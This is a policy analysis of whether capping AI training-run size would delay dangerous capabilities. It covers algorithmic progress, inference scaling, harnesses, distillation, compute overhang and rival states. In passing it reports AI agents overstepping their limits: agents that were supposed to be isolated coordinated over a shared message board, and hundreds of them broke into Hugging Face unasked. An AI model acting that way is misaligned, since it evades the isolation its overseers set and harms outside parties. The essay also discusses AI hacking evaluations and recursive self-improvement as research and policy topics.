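The study has important gaps. It counts only published experiments, so it misses failed attempts and much of the later work to check that an idea still helps in large models. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". The study also leaves out post-training and the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

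It also gives every innovation equal weight. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that two changes produced most of the gains, the number of innovations a cap allows is a poor guide to how much progress it allows. Losing half of them could eliminate almost none of the progress or nearly all of it, depending on which ones are lost.

These gaps matter most for a very low cap. Under a cap at today's level, researchers could still test a new method in a run as large as today's largest. They could not find out whether it would work even better in a larger run, but the cap would also bar them from using it in one.

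### Could AI speed up its own research?

All the estimates so far assume A grows fairly steadily. Its growth could instead accelerate through a feedback loop in which better AI systems help find better algorithms, which in turn produce better AI systems.

Cunningham and colleagues call it self-sustaining acceleration if AI systems can make progress faster and faster with no growth in human staff or computing. With training compute fixed, they find that this happens when:

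return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × 6.5 > 1

The return to research is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency rises when total research effort rises by 1 per cent. Its estimated value is 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Progress then accelerates only if each additional ECI point raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

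A 1 per cent rise in efficiency adds 0.065 ECI points. If each point makes research 15 per cent more productive, that gain raises research effort by about 1 per cent, which is just enough to keep efficiency growing at the same rate. If each point adds only 9 per cent, research effort rises by less than 0.6 per cent, and progress gradually slows unless companies add more people or chips.

The paper's rough estimate of the actual figure is 9 per cent per ECI point. Engineers at Anthropic reported that Claude made them four times as productive, compared with little clear benefit when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out. Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 ECI points above that model, so a fourfold gain works out to about 9 per cent per point. The paper says fourfold is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4- to twofold, which would be only 2 to 4 per cent per point. Even these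 figures may overstate the effect on research as a whole, since part of research is waiting for experiments.

The 15 per cent threshold depends on the same uncertain estimate of algorithmic progress as the rest of this analysis. If efficiency has grown sixfold a year rather than threefold, while research inputs have only tripled each year, the threshold falls to about 9 per cent. With tenfold growth it falls to about 7 per cent, and Anthropic's self-reported gains would exceed it. But research inputs may now be growing more than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold. It is plausible that AI progress has not yet become self-sustaining, but the margin is smaller than the comparison of 9 with 15 per cent suggests.

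The loop might also weaken. If the min(A, T) formula is even partly right, better algorithms would eventually stop improving models trained under a cap, so the models would stop improving the research. AI systems might help with only some parts of the work. Suppose half the compute in a training run goes to a process that AI can't improve. Even if AI eliminated the other half, the run would be only twice as efficient.

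METR found signs of such limits when it asked AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements quickly, but their progress nearly stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human contributors kept finding improvements for roughly $2,500 per 1 per cent of extra speed.

But AI systems are getting better at this work. Anthropic compared its models' choices in AI research with those of its human researchers. By April 2026, its Mythos Preview model made the better choice 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for Claude models of 2025. The 9 per cent figure is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the benefit of each additional point to rise.

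Below the threshold, progress under a cap would depend on companies continuing to add researchers and experimental compute, which the cap would still allow. Above the threshold, progress could speed up even if companies stopped adding either. Limiting the size of training runs would do little to prevent that speedup unless better methods stopped helping at the capped size.

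## What existing models gain without a larger training run

A company under a cap can also improve a model it has already trained. It can give the model more post-training, let it reason for longer before it answers, surround it with better software, or run many copies of it on one problem. A cap at today's level would restrict only the post-training, by counting it towards the model's training total.

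### More post-training

Reinforcement learning teaches a reasoning model to write out long workings before it answers, because attempts with good workings tend to score better. The gains have been large for the compute involved. DeepSeek's R1-Zero scored 10 per cent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, when its reinforcement learning began, and 71 per cent after 8,000 training steps, according to Epoch AI. Those steps took about a fifth as much compute as the model's pre-training. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, GPT-4o scored 48 per cent and o1 scored 77 per cent. But o1 also spends longer on each answer, so its extra training doesn't explain the whole gain.

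GPT-5 is the closest thing to a natural experiment, because it beat GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, such as coding and search, even though its final training run was probably smaller. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to post-training. Until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New post-training techniques for reasoning then let them cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training performs as well as one with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of the old post-training. The tenfold figure is rough, because it is based on limited data and varies between benchmarks.

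OpenAI could have applied the same techniques to GPT-4.5, and the result would presumably have been better. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. A large model is slow to run through its training tasks, the methods needed a lot of testing, and good tasks were scarce. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were ahead at coding. So GPT-5 shows what OpenAI could do quickly with a smaller model, but not that a larger run would have been useless.

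Some evidence suggests that larger training runs still improved models. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the newsletter writer tmychow used eight Llama 3 models of different sizes to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pre-training compute. GPT-4.5, which had about ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, did at least as well as that trend predicted. But in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller, cheaper model from Anthropic.

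A gain like GPT-5's is hard to repeat, because post-training started from such a small share of the total. Suppose a developer under a cap of 5×10²⁶ FLOP spends 1 per cent of it on post-training. It can raise that share to half, a 50-fold increase, if it halves its pre-training. After that, post-training can at most double, and only if the developer gives up pre-training altogether. (The numbers are illustrative.)

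Companies would reach this limit without a cap too, but they could then pay for a larger run. Epoch AI cited an estimate that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every four months, and judged in September 2025 that this growth could not last much more than a year. It predicted that OpenAI would return to larger runs with GPT-6. The prediction seems to have been right, since GPT-6 Astra came from the company's largest run so far.

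More reinforcement learning may also bring poor returns. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord used benchmark results from OpenAI's reasoning models to compare it with more inference, the computing done when a model is used. Matching the gain from 100 times as much inference typically took 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. If the same relationship holds for smaller increases, the 50-fold increase in the illustration would help about as much as letting the model reason seven times as long, since seven is roughly the square root of 50. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data on reinforcement learning is thin, which is a fair objection to Ord's exact ratio but doesn't affect the simpler point that a share of a fixed total can't keep growing tenfold.

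### Longer reasoning

A cap on training runs does not limit how much compute a company uses for inference. The company can let a model write millions of tokens on one task, which gives the model room to abandon an approach that isn't working and try another. When the text becomes too long for the model to process at once, the software replaces the older part with a summary, a technique called compaction.

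The best measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic much larger token budgets than evaluators usually allow. They used compaction and let the models submit new answers repeatedly. They also calculated the results of splitting the largest budget between ten independent attempts and counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded.

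| Benchmark | Increase in token budget | Average gain, in points | Further gain from splitting the largest budget ten ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 18.9 |
| TerminalBench (work at a computer's command line) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 2.8 |
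| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 28.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because evaluators already allow large budgets there and the increase was less than twofold. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on them by about 25 per cent. On HealthBench, by contrast, the models' scores barely moved even though the budget grew more than 600-fold.

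AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work. A model gets clear feedback when it runs a program or attempts a break-in, but not when it gives medical advice. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts raised the models' success rate by 25.2 points when the models received feedback on whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when they didn't. People who use a model for real work usually can't provide that feedback, because they don't already know the answer.

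The largest measured effect is in hacking. AISI uses a time horizon like METR's, set at 80 per cent reliability. For frontier models in spring 2026, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted this horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. The upper figure is uncertain, since AISI says the longest task in its suite of narrow hacking tests takes 12 hours. AISI also has a longer exercise called The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

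In tests that AISI ran with the security company Irregular, an average attempt cost only about $10 with a limit of 50 million tokens, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

Each gain costs more than the last, however, because each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30 per cent of the time with 50 million. If the pattern continued, another 25 points would take 25 times as many tokens, or 1.25 billion, and cost perhaps $250 an attempt. That is still far less than the cost of a week of an expert's time, but a third step of the same size would cost more than $6,000. The pattern cannot continue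 indefinitely, and for some models it has already ended. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving at a low level well before the budget ran out.

Newer models make better use of a large token budget than older ones do. One recent model's hacking horizon rose from about 40 minutes at the smaller budget to about 4 hours at the larger one, while older models gained less. Part of the apparent benefit of longer reasoning therefore comes from having a better model. If a cap slowed model improvement, it would probably also slow the growth in what models could do with more tokens. It would not remove the gains that today's models already offer, which few customers have yet paid for.

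A company pays for a training run once, but it pays for longer reasoning every time somebody uses the model. Ord therefore expects most further gains from reasoning models to make them orders of magnitude more expensive to run. Epoch AI responds that the price of reaching any given level of capability falls fast, so a result that is expensive today may be affordable fairly soon. Both can be right if the most advanced capabilities stay expensive while earlier ones become cheap.

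Lawyers noticed early that this would be a problem for rules based on training compute. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo argued in January 2025 that reasoning at inference could let capability keep rising while the training compute that triggers regulation stayed the same. He also thought that pre-training might be reaching its limits, which looks less likely after GPT-6 Astra, but his point about the trigger holds either way.

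### Better software around the model

Everyone who uses a model does so through software that controls the model's input, memory and access to tools. Evaluators call this software a harness, and improving it requires no training.

Results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, show how much a harness can matter. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so a model must discover the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published the day OpenAI released the model, reports a score of 62.7 per cent on the standard harness and 99.9 per cent on one that uses OpenAI's own context management. The higher score cost about $19,000 to achieve, and the lower one about $26,000.

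The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes down. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction when the record grows long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published in July, explains why this matters. OpenAI reviewed games played by its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves as the record grew. Fixing both problems raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent and reduced the number of tokens it produced to about a sixth.

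OpenAI had an interest in that result, but ARC Prize itself ran the later tests of Astra. The headline scores for Astra come from different reasoning settings, but the gap is still large when the setting is the same. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard harness and 98.6 per cent on the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra still scored 96.7 per cent on the adapter with reasoning switched off. In these games, keeping a memory of earlier work raised scores more than thinking longer about the next move.

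The adapter mostly removed a handicap, so the 37-point gain doesn't show that good software adds that much to whatever a model can do. On the standard harness, Astra kept only what it wrote down, while a person playing one of these games remembers what she was thinking a minute ago. A company can fix its model's memory only once, and OpenAI already used both settings in its products. The benchmark is also narrow. Its games have fixed rules and definite goals, which ARC Prize contrasts with the complexity of the real world, and the foundation says it is not claiming that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence.

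The harness also accounts for less than half of the gap in the most widely shared comparison, which set Astra's 99.9 per cent against Sol's 7.8 per cent. TNW, which had published that comparison itself, notes that Sol's figure came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on that harness, so the new model added about 55 points before anyone changed the software. Sol with the better settings reached only 38.3 per cent, though on a different set of games. If a cap had stopped OpenAI from training Astra, the company would have had only Sol and a good harness, which on this evidence is a much weaker combination.

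Tools are the other part of the software, and there may be more left to gain from them. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a setup where it could write and run its own code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict where the guards would move. Such programs do work that a model would otherwise do slowly and less reliably. But Astra had to be good enough to write them, and a weaker model would have gained less from the same tools.

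### Many copies at once

Once a company has a model, it can run as many copies as its chips allow. The simplest way to use them is to give every copy the same problem and keep the best answer. The last column of AISI's results compares ten short attempts with one long attempt on the same total budget. The short attempts did much better on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, but only slightly better on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, where a model needs a long run to make progress.

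These figures overstate the method's benefit because they count a task as solved if any of the ten attempts was right, and somebody still has to find the right one. That is easy when a test program can check the answers and hard when ten models give ten plausible pieces of advice. McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models gained less from independent attempts on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, three of the most recent models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one, though that comparison used only 12 problems.

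Copies that divide up a job might achieve more than copies that repeat it. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had groups of agents rebuild the database program SQLite. Planning agents split the project into parts and worker agents carried them out. With xAI's Grok 4.5, the new system reached the 80 per cent mark in four hours, while an older system for coordinating agents got so out of control that Cursor had to pause it in under two hours. Cursor also tried using a frontier model for the planning and a cheap, fast one for the rest. Quality stayed about the same, but costs varied enormously. Cursor was testing its own product on one task, and SQLite is unusually well known. Still, the test suggests that poor coordination was holding the agents back, and a company can improve coordination without a new training run.

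METR found that in the July break-in at Hugging Face, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been exchanging messages on a shared board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The incident shows that large groups of today's agents can coordinate over several days without a human organising them. It is a poor measure of how much cooperation adds, because nobody knows what one agent would have managed alone.

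The number of chips limits how many copies of a model can run at once. A scale cap would not reduce the supply of chips, and might free more of them for running copies if companies reassigned those they had reserved for larger training runs. Some work also has to happen in order. A thousand agents can test a thousand ideas at once, but they can't shorten a month-long experiment.

### How distillation spreads what the frontier can do

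Distillation helps the best model less than it helps other developers' models. In some versions, a student model learns to copy the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to each possible next word. Those probabilities contain more information than ordinary text, which records only the word that somebody chose. An early student model, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 40 per cent fewer parameters, using 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute. Meta also used distillation from a much larger model, Behemoth, to help train its small and medium-sized Llama 4 models.

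DistilBERT was a small language model tested on the benchmarks of its day, so its 97 per cent figure is not a reliable guide to how a model distilled from GPT-6 Astra would perform. Distillation does not advance the frontier, so the leading company under a cap would benefit mainly from lower costs. It could serve more customers with the same chips, or let a cheap model reason for longer at the same price.

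Competitors would gain more. Epoch AI estimates that frontier abilities are likely to become widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year, through open models that run on a personal computer. Distillation, better training methods and cheaper chips all contribute to this. A cap at today's level would permit nearly all of this progress, because training such small models takes far less compute than the limit allows. The number of people who can use a model as capable as today's best could therefore keep growing under a cap, and those people would not have to keep the safeguards its developer built in.

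### What today's models can already do

This spread matters much more if today's models can do harm, and OpenAI thinks its flagship can. In *Path to Astra*, it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework for dangerous capabilities, which none of its models had reached before. In OpenAI test results listed by the programmer Simon Willison, Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of security skills, and Sol scored 78.5. On the harder ExploitGym, Astra scored 42.4 and Sol 30.3.

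Those are a company's figures for its own product, but AISI's tests of older models support the same conclusion. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in AISI's narrow suite, even with only 2.5 million tokens. Neither needed the large token budgets that had greatly helped earlier models. The tasks are exercises, and a real company may have defenders who notice an intruder. However, OpenAI's agents did get into a real company, Hugging Face, without anyone asking them to.

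The evidence on chemical and biological weapons is less direct. It would be unsafe to let a novice try to build a weapon with a model's help, so developers rely on partial tests and expert judgment. MIRI's researchers observed that some companies now say they cannot rule out that their models would give substantial help, which is much weaker than showing that the models would.

A cap cannot remove any of these abilities. Ordering the companies to delete a dangerous model would not be enough either. *The Closing Window* argues that rival states might never be able to confirm that every copy was gone, even if it was. The parameters of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a cheap disk. The paper suggests that while such a model exists, inspectors could either look for forbidden uses, such as weapons design, or verify that chips run only approved models. Either method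 would have to cover even small groups of chips, so its author would much rather governments prevented such models from being trained.

For models that companies keep on their own servers, the practical protection is to refuse dangerous requests, reserve the strongest hacking abilities for vetted customers, and watch for misuse. These measures have to work for large numbers of users. OpenAI first gave Astra to a limited set of organisations, but it planned to open the model to all paying ChatGPT subscribers within days. The measures also have to cover a company's own use of its models, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

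Safety testing would also have to change under a cap. A model that passed its tests in January may no longer be safe in December, even with the same parameters, because customers may by then be running it with 20 times the tokens, a better memory and a few hundred cooperating copies. AISI warns that a larger budget alone could push a model past a threshold that matters for security. Deployment rules would therefore need to require new tests whenever the software or budgets around a model changed substantially, even without further training.

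## How long a cap delays a dangerous capability, and what follows when it is lifted

A cap's safety value depends on how long it delays more dangerous models, because it cannot make existing ones safer. A simple formula gives a rough estimate of that delay.

### Calculating the delay

Suppose a dangerous capability needs G times the effective compute of today's best model. Let a be the yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency and t the yearly growth in the compute of the largest run. Under a cap at today's level, only efficiency grows, so after n years effective compute is aⁿ times today's. Without a cap it is (a × t)ⁿ. The capability arrives when that number reaches G:

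years under a cap = ln G / ln a

years without a cap = ln G / ln(a × t)

The table shows the results for a capability that needs 100 times today's effective compute, if the largest run would grow 4.5-fold a year without a cap. Both numbers are assumptions.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Years under a cap | Years without a cap | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 11.4 | 2.4 | 8.9 |
| 3x | 4.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
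| 10x | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

Cunningham and colleagues use a slope of 6.5 ECI points for each unit of the natural logarithm. At that slope, a hundredfold increase adds 30 points, almost twice the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8.

Nobody knows the true value of G, but it does not affect the ratio between the arrival times with and without a cap. With threefold efficiency growth, a dangerous capability takes about 2.4 times as long to arrive under a cap, so the cap delays the nearest capabilities least. A capability that is five months away without a cap would arrive after a year with one, and a capability five years away would arrive after almost 12.

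The delay also shrinks if training runs would have grown more slowly without a cap. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between starting a project and releasing the product. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* adds that continued scaling would require the world to build computing capacity faster, when capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year. If the largest run only doubled every year, threefold efficiency growth would give a delay of 1.6 years instead of the table's 2.4, and tenfold growth would give less than six months.

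### When the delay would be permanent or negligible

The delay would last as long as the cap if, before effective compute reached G, either research stalled or better methods stopped helping at a fixed run size, as they do in the min(A, T) formula. Cunningham and colleagues point out that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required more and more research effort. Treating a as constant therefore means assuming that companies keep adding researchers, experimental compute or AI systems that do research.

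The delay would be negligible if G is close to 1. Some dangerous capabilities may need only more post-training, a larger token budget or better software around an existing model, and a cap on run size would hardly delay those.

A feedback loop could also shorten the delay. Suppose AI systems speed up research so much that efficiency grows threefold in the first year, ninefold in the second and 81-fold in the third. The hundredfold capability would then arrive after 2.3 years under a cap and 1.5 years without one, a delay of about nine months. In practice the delay might be a little longer, because models would improve more slowly under a cap and so help researchers less.

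In the same illustration, a cap becomes less effective as the loop gets stronger. In the first year it removes 58 per cent of the growth in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale, but in the third it removes only about 25 per cent, because larger runs would have contributed a smaller share of the progress by then.

### Why a lasting limit would have to fall

A government that wanted to hold capability steady would have to lower the cap as fast as efficiency rose. Under the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in MIRI's draft agreement, developers could not match a model that takes 5×10²⁶ FLOP to train today until better methods made up for the 500-fold difference in operations.

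| Yearly growth in efficiency | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP matches 5×10²⁶ today | Cap that holds capability steady after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 5.7 | 5.6×10²⁵ FLOP |
| 10x | 2.7 | 5×10²⁴ FLOP |
| 60x | 1.5 | 1.4×10²³ FLOP |

The 60-fold rate comes from MIRI's study of catch-up, which is the right measure for small runs. If many of the gains work only at large scale, small runs would benefit less and the limit could fall more slowly.

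MIRI designed its agreement so that the thresholds could change. A fixed schedule for lowering the cap would be simpler, but the authority could easily choose the wrong rate. If each year the authority cut the cap to a third while efficiency grew tenfold, effective compute would still more than triple annually.

A falling cap would also be much more expensive than a fixed one, because it would soon forbid runs as large as those companies had done the year before. Companies could still make equally good models more cheaply and spend more on inference. But they couldn't use better training methods to improve their best models, so the cap would lose most of its economic advantage over a training halt.

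Smaller runs are also harder to detect. A thousand H100s running at half their peak speed would finish a 10²⁴ FLOP run in just over three weeks. MIRI estimates that such a run would cost around a million dollars.

Eventually there may be no workable limit left. In the hundredfold example, the dangerous capability would take 5×10²⁸ FLOP with today's methods. If efficiency grew threefold a year, that would fall in about 14 years to 10²² FLOP, the level below which MIRI's agreement does not require a declaration. Tenfold growth would take about seven years, and 60-fold growth less than four. Such long extrapolations are very uncertain. A comment in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* argues that sudden architectural breakthroughs which work with far less than frontier compute have been rare. But steady progress could make the limit unworkable without such a breakthrough.

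### Limits on research

Peter Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months, because methods keep improving. He cites estimates that efficiency grows between threefold and 60-fold a year. Larger training runs have been adding about a fivefold gain each year. Efficiency improvements would provide the same gain in less than five months at the 60-fold rate, and in almost 18 months at the threefold rate. "A few months" therefore fits the high estimates better than the low ones, but a cap meant to last many years would probably need research restrictions at either rate.

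Barnett would restrict only research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. Inspectors could track leading researchers and interview them regularly. Relatively few people can advance the frontier, so a government would find it hard to recruit many of them into a secret project without anyone noticing.

Barnett raises several problems with this himself. Researchers could move to countries that refuse inspections. A state with a classified AI programme might not let inspectors in, and a state without one would still have to prove to its rivals that it had none. If AI systems learn to do the research, restrictions aimed at people would achieve much less.

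Defining the forbidden research would also be difficult. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety with capabilities, and thinks regulators would struggle to separate the two because companies know much more about the work. For example, a method that lets researchers train a safer model with less compute also lets them train a more capable one with the same compute. A strict ban would therefore stop some of the safety work that the delay is supposed to make time for.

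With MIRI's list of permitted algorithms, part of this problem is avoided because the checks cover what developers use in monitored runs, not what they discover, but unused discoveries would still accumulate. Under one proposed US–China agreement, companies could study new algorithms, but an international body would decide which ones they could use. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that anyone who broke the agreement could start using all the banned methods almost at once. Barnett rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, so a later ban on research could not undo what people learned in a cap's first years.

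### What happens when the cap ends

A similar reserve would build up in hardware. This reserve, called a compute overhang, is computing capacity that accumulates during a restriction and that developers can use as soon as the restriction ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* proposes measuring it by how much more compute developers could put into a training run if the rules allowed it.

The world's total AI chip capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. If the largest possible run grows at the same rate, companies could do a run about 36 times larger than the limit when a three-year cap ends. The computing power of the largest single data centre has been doubling every seven months, which gives almost the same result.

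Growth in chip capacity may be slowing, though. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that quarterly additions to the world's capacity had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. If total capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, the overhang after three years would be 16-fold.

These figures assume that the largest run already uses as many chips as a company can spare, but a run capped at 5×10²⁶ FLOP would need far fewer. Half of the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could do a run more than eight times as large in four months. Companies could also take over chips that now do other work, since most AI computing is not part of the frontier companies' own operations.

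An overhang can cancel much of the delay. The next table assumes that efficiency grows threefold, that runs would grow 4.5-fold without a cap, and that runs become 36 times larger as soon as a three-year cap ends.

| Effective compute needed | Arrival without a cap | Arrival if the cap ends after three years | Arrival if the cap stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 0.9 years | 2.1 years | 2.1 years |
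| 100 times | 1.8 years | 3.0 years | 4.2 years |
| 1,000 times | 2.7 years | 3.0 years | 6.3 years |

A capability that needs 1,000 times today's effective compute would arrive only about four months late, even though the cap lasted three years. The change would also be abrupt, because a run 36 times larger would add about 23 ECI points in a single step. Governments and companies would have much less experience with intermediate models than they would without a cap.

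Real companies would take longer to catch up, because a large run lasts months and engineers often encounter new problems when they scale up. An AI Impacts essay describes two extreme possibilities. In one, a developer that pauses larger runs quickly catches up to where it would have been without the pause. In the other, it resumes its old rate of progress and stays behind by the length of the pause. The essay places the likely outcome somewhere between the two but doesn't say where.

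There is little historical evidence on this question. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* looked for technologies that jumped back to their old trend after a restriction and found none. A later comment on it reports a possible exception in the US Navy, whose total tonnage seems to show an overhang between the world wars. Italy's navy may show one too, but those of the other great powers do not. None of these cases closely resembles AI, where the restricted companies could keep buying the most important input while the cap was in place.

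A cap may leave a larger overhang than either a full stop or a training halt because it costs companies less. A full stop would cut off much of the revenue that pays for new chips, and a training halt would at least give companies less reason to rent chips for research. Under a cap, companies would keep their revenue, continue their research and still hope to do larger runs later.

A cap would give companies another reason to buy hardware suited to inference. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Hardware suited to inference could still do a lot of reinforcement learning, since much of that work consists of generating answers.

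### Ways to limit the overhang

Governments could raise the limit in steps instead of removing it all at once. If they raised it 4.5-fold a year while chip capacity kept growing 3.3-fold, a 36-fold overhang would take almost 12 years to disappear. If they raised it tenfold a year, the overhang would disappear in a little over three years, but larger runs would then add to capability much faster than they did before the cap. Gradual release also requires governments to stay in control, so it wouldn't help if an agreement suddenly collapsed.

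They could also make new chips less useful for training. If chips for serving customers had to be installed in the small, poorly connected groups that Scher and Thiergart suggest, companies could still earn money from them but would need time to rebuild them into a training cluster, and inspectors might notice the work.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends the most drastic remedy, which it calls Plan A. Under the plan, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Companies publish their frontier research, and chip capacity continues to grow. If the agreement fails, the parties destroy the computing capacity built since it began.

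In Forethought's description, nearly all American data centres would be in Mongolia, and their chips would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep working. China's data centres would be in Canada, and their chips would depend on messages from the United States. Each country could therefore switch off or destroy the other's chips if it detected cheating. The plan's name for this is mutually assured compute destruction.

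Plan A needs such a threat because its overhang would be enormous. Forethought estimates that computing capacity would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, about five times faster. If the agreement failed in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year might take two weeks.

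By the same rule, the 36-fold overhang from a three-year scale cap would speed up an intelligence explosion about 12-fold. The comparison is inexact because Plan A holds back dangerous research, while a scale cap would let companies use their new chips for experiments and running AI researchers. Much of the acceleration could therefore happen during the cap.

Forethought doubts that either country would carry out the threat. If China caught the United States cheating, it would have to choose between racing with both countries' data centres intact and responding in a way that led to the destruction of both. Destroying the data centres would not necessarily help China win, because the Americans might already have copied their new models and algorithms elsewhere. To prevent a quick recovery, the two countries might also have to destroy chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them, which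 together could make up most of the physical economy by the late 2030s.

The threat would also have to work within days, before the cheater finished or moved its models. Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could detect a violation and bomb the data centres without human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could destroy much of the world's computing and possibly start a war.

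*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises a different objection, that Plan A explains how each side could destroy the other's chips but not how the parties would make decisions together. If so, they might have no agreed way to settle a dispute before one side destroyed the other's chips.

Forethought would begin by limiting hardware instead, with a ban on new data centres and chip factories, and let AI improve slowly through better software. Governments could add chips later if that proved safer, but people would be very reluctant to destroy chips that already existed. But software progress may produce models whose reasoning is harder for people to read, and it is also more likely to leak to secret projects.

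A cap on training runs without a limit on chips pushes companies to seek progress through software while their hardware keeps accumulating. Limiting chips too would prevent the hardware buildup, but AI companies and chip makers would lose much of the growth that made the cap acceptable to them.

### Rivals outside the cap

If the United States alone adopted a cap, Chinese developers could keep scaling up. How quickly they caught up would depend on how far behind they are now and how much of their progress comes from copying American work.

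Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. More recent data on open models, many of them Chinese, suggest a smaller gap. Since January 2026, the best open models have been about four months behind the best closed ones.

These figures measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that this is different from how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. The AI Futures Project estimates that the US leads in capability by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models and use algorithms that Americans discovered, so they would progress more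 slowly if they had to do more of the work themselves.

A cap would give Americans somewhat longer than a halt, because their models would keep improving. Suppose China is seven months behind, its algorithms improve as fast as America's, and its largest runs grow 4.5-fold a year. It would draw level in about 12 months:

7 months × ln(3 × 4.5) / ln 4.5 ≈ 12 months

If its runs grew only 2.5-fold a year, it would take about 20 months.

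China's shortage of chips makes the slower case plausible. Epoch AI estimates that 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest. But Horinger may be big enough for China to reach an American cap of 5×10²⁶ FLOP before its data centres match America's. Epoch AI estimated that a previous largest data centre had roughly 700,000 H100s, so Horinger probably has the equivalent of at least 49,000. At half their peak speed, these would finish a run of that size in about eight months.

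The AI Futures Project argues that slowing American development would also slow China's, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to copy and fewer new methods to steal. This argument is weaker for a scale cap than for a halt, because Americans under a cap would look for ways to get more out of a fixed amount of compute. Those methods would be especially useful to rivals with few chips.

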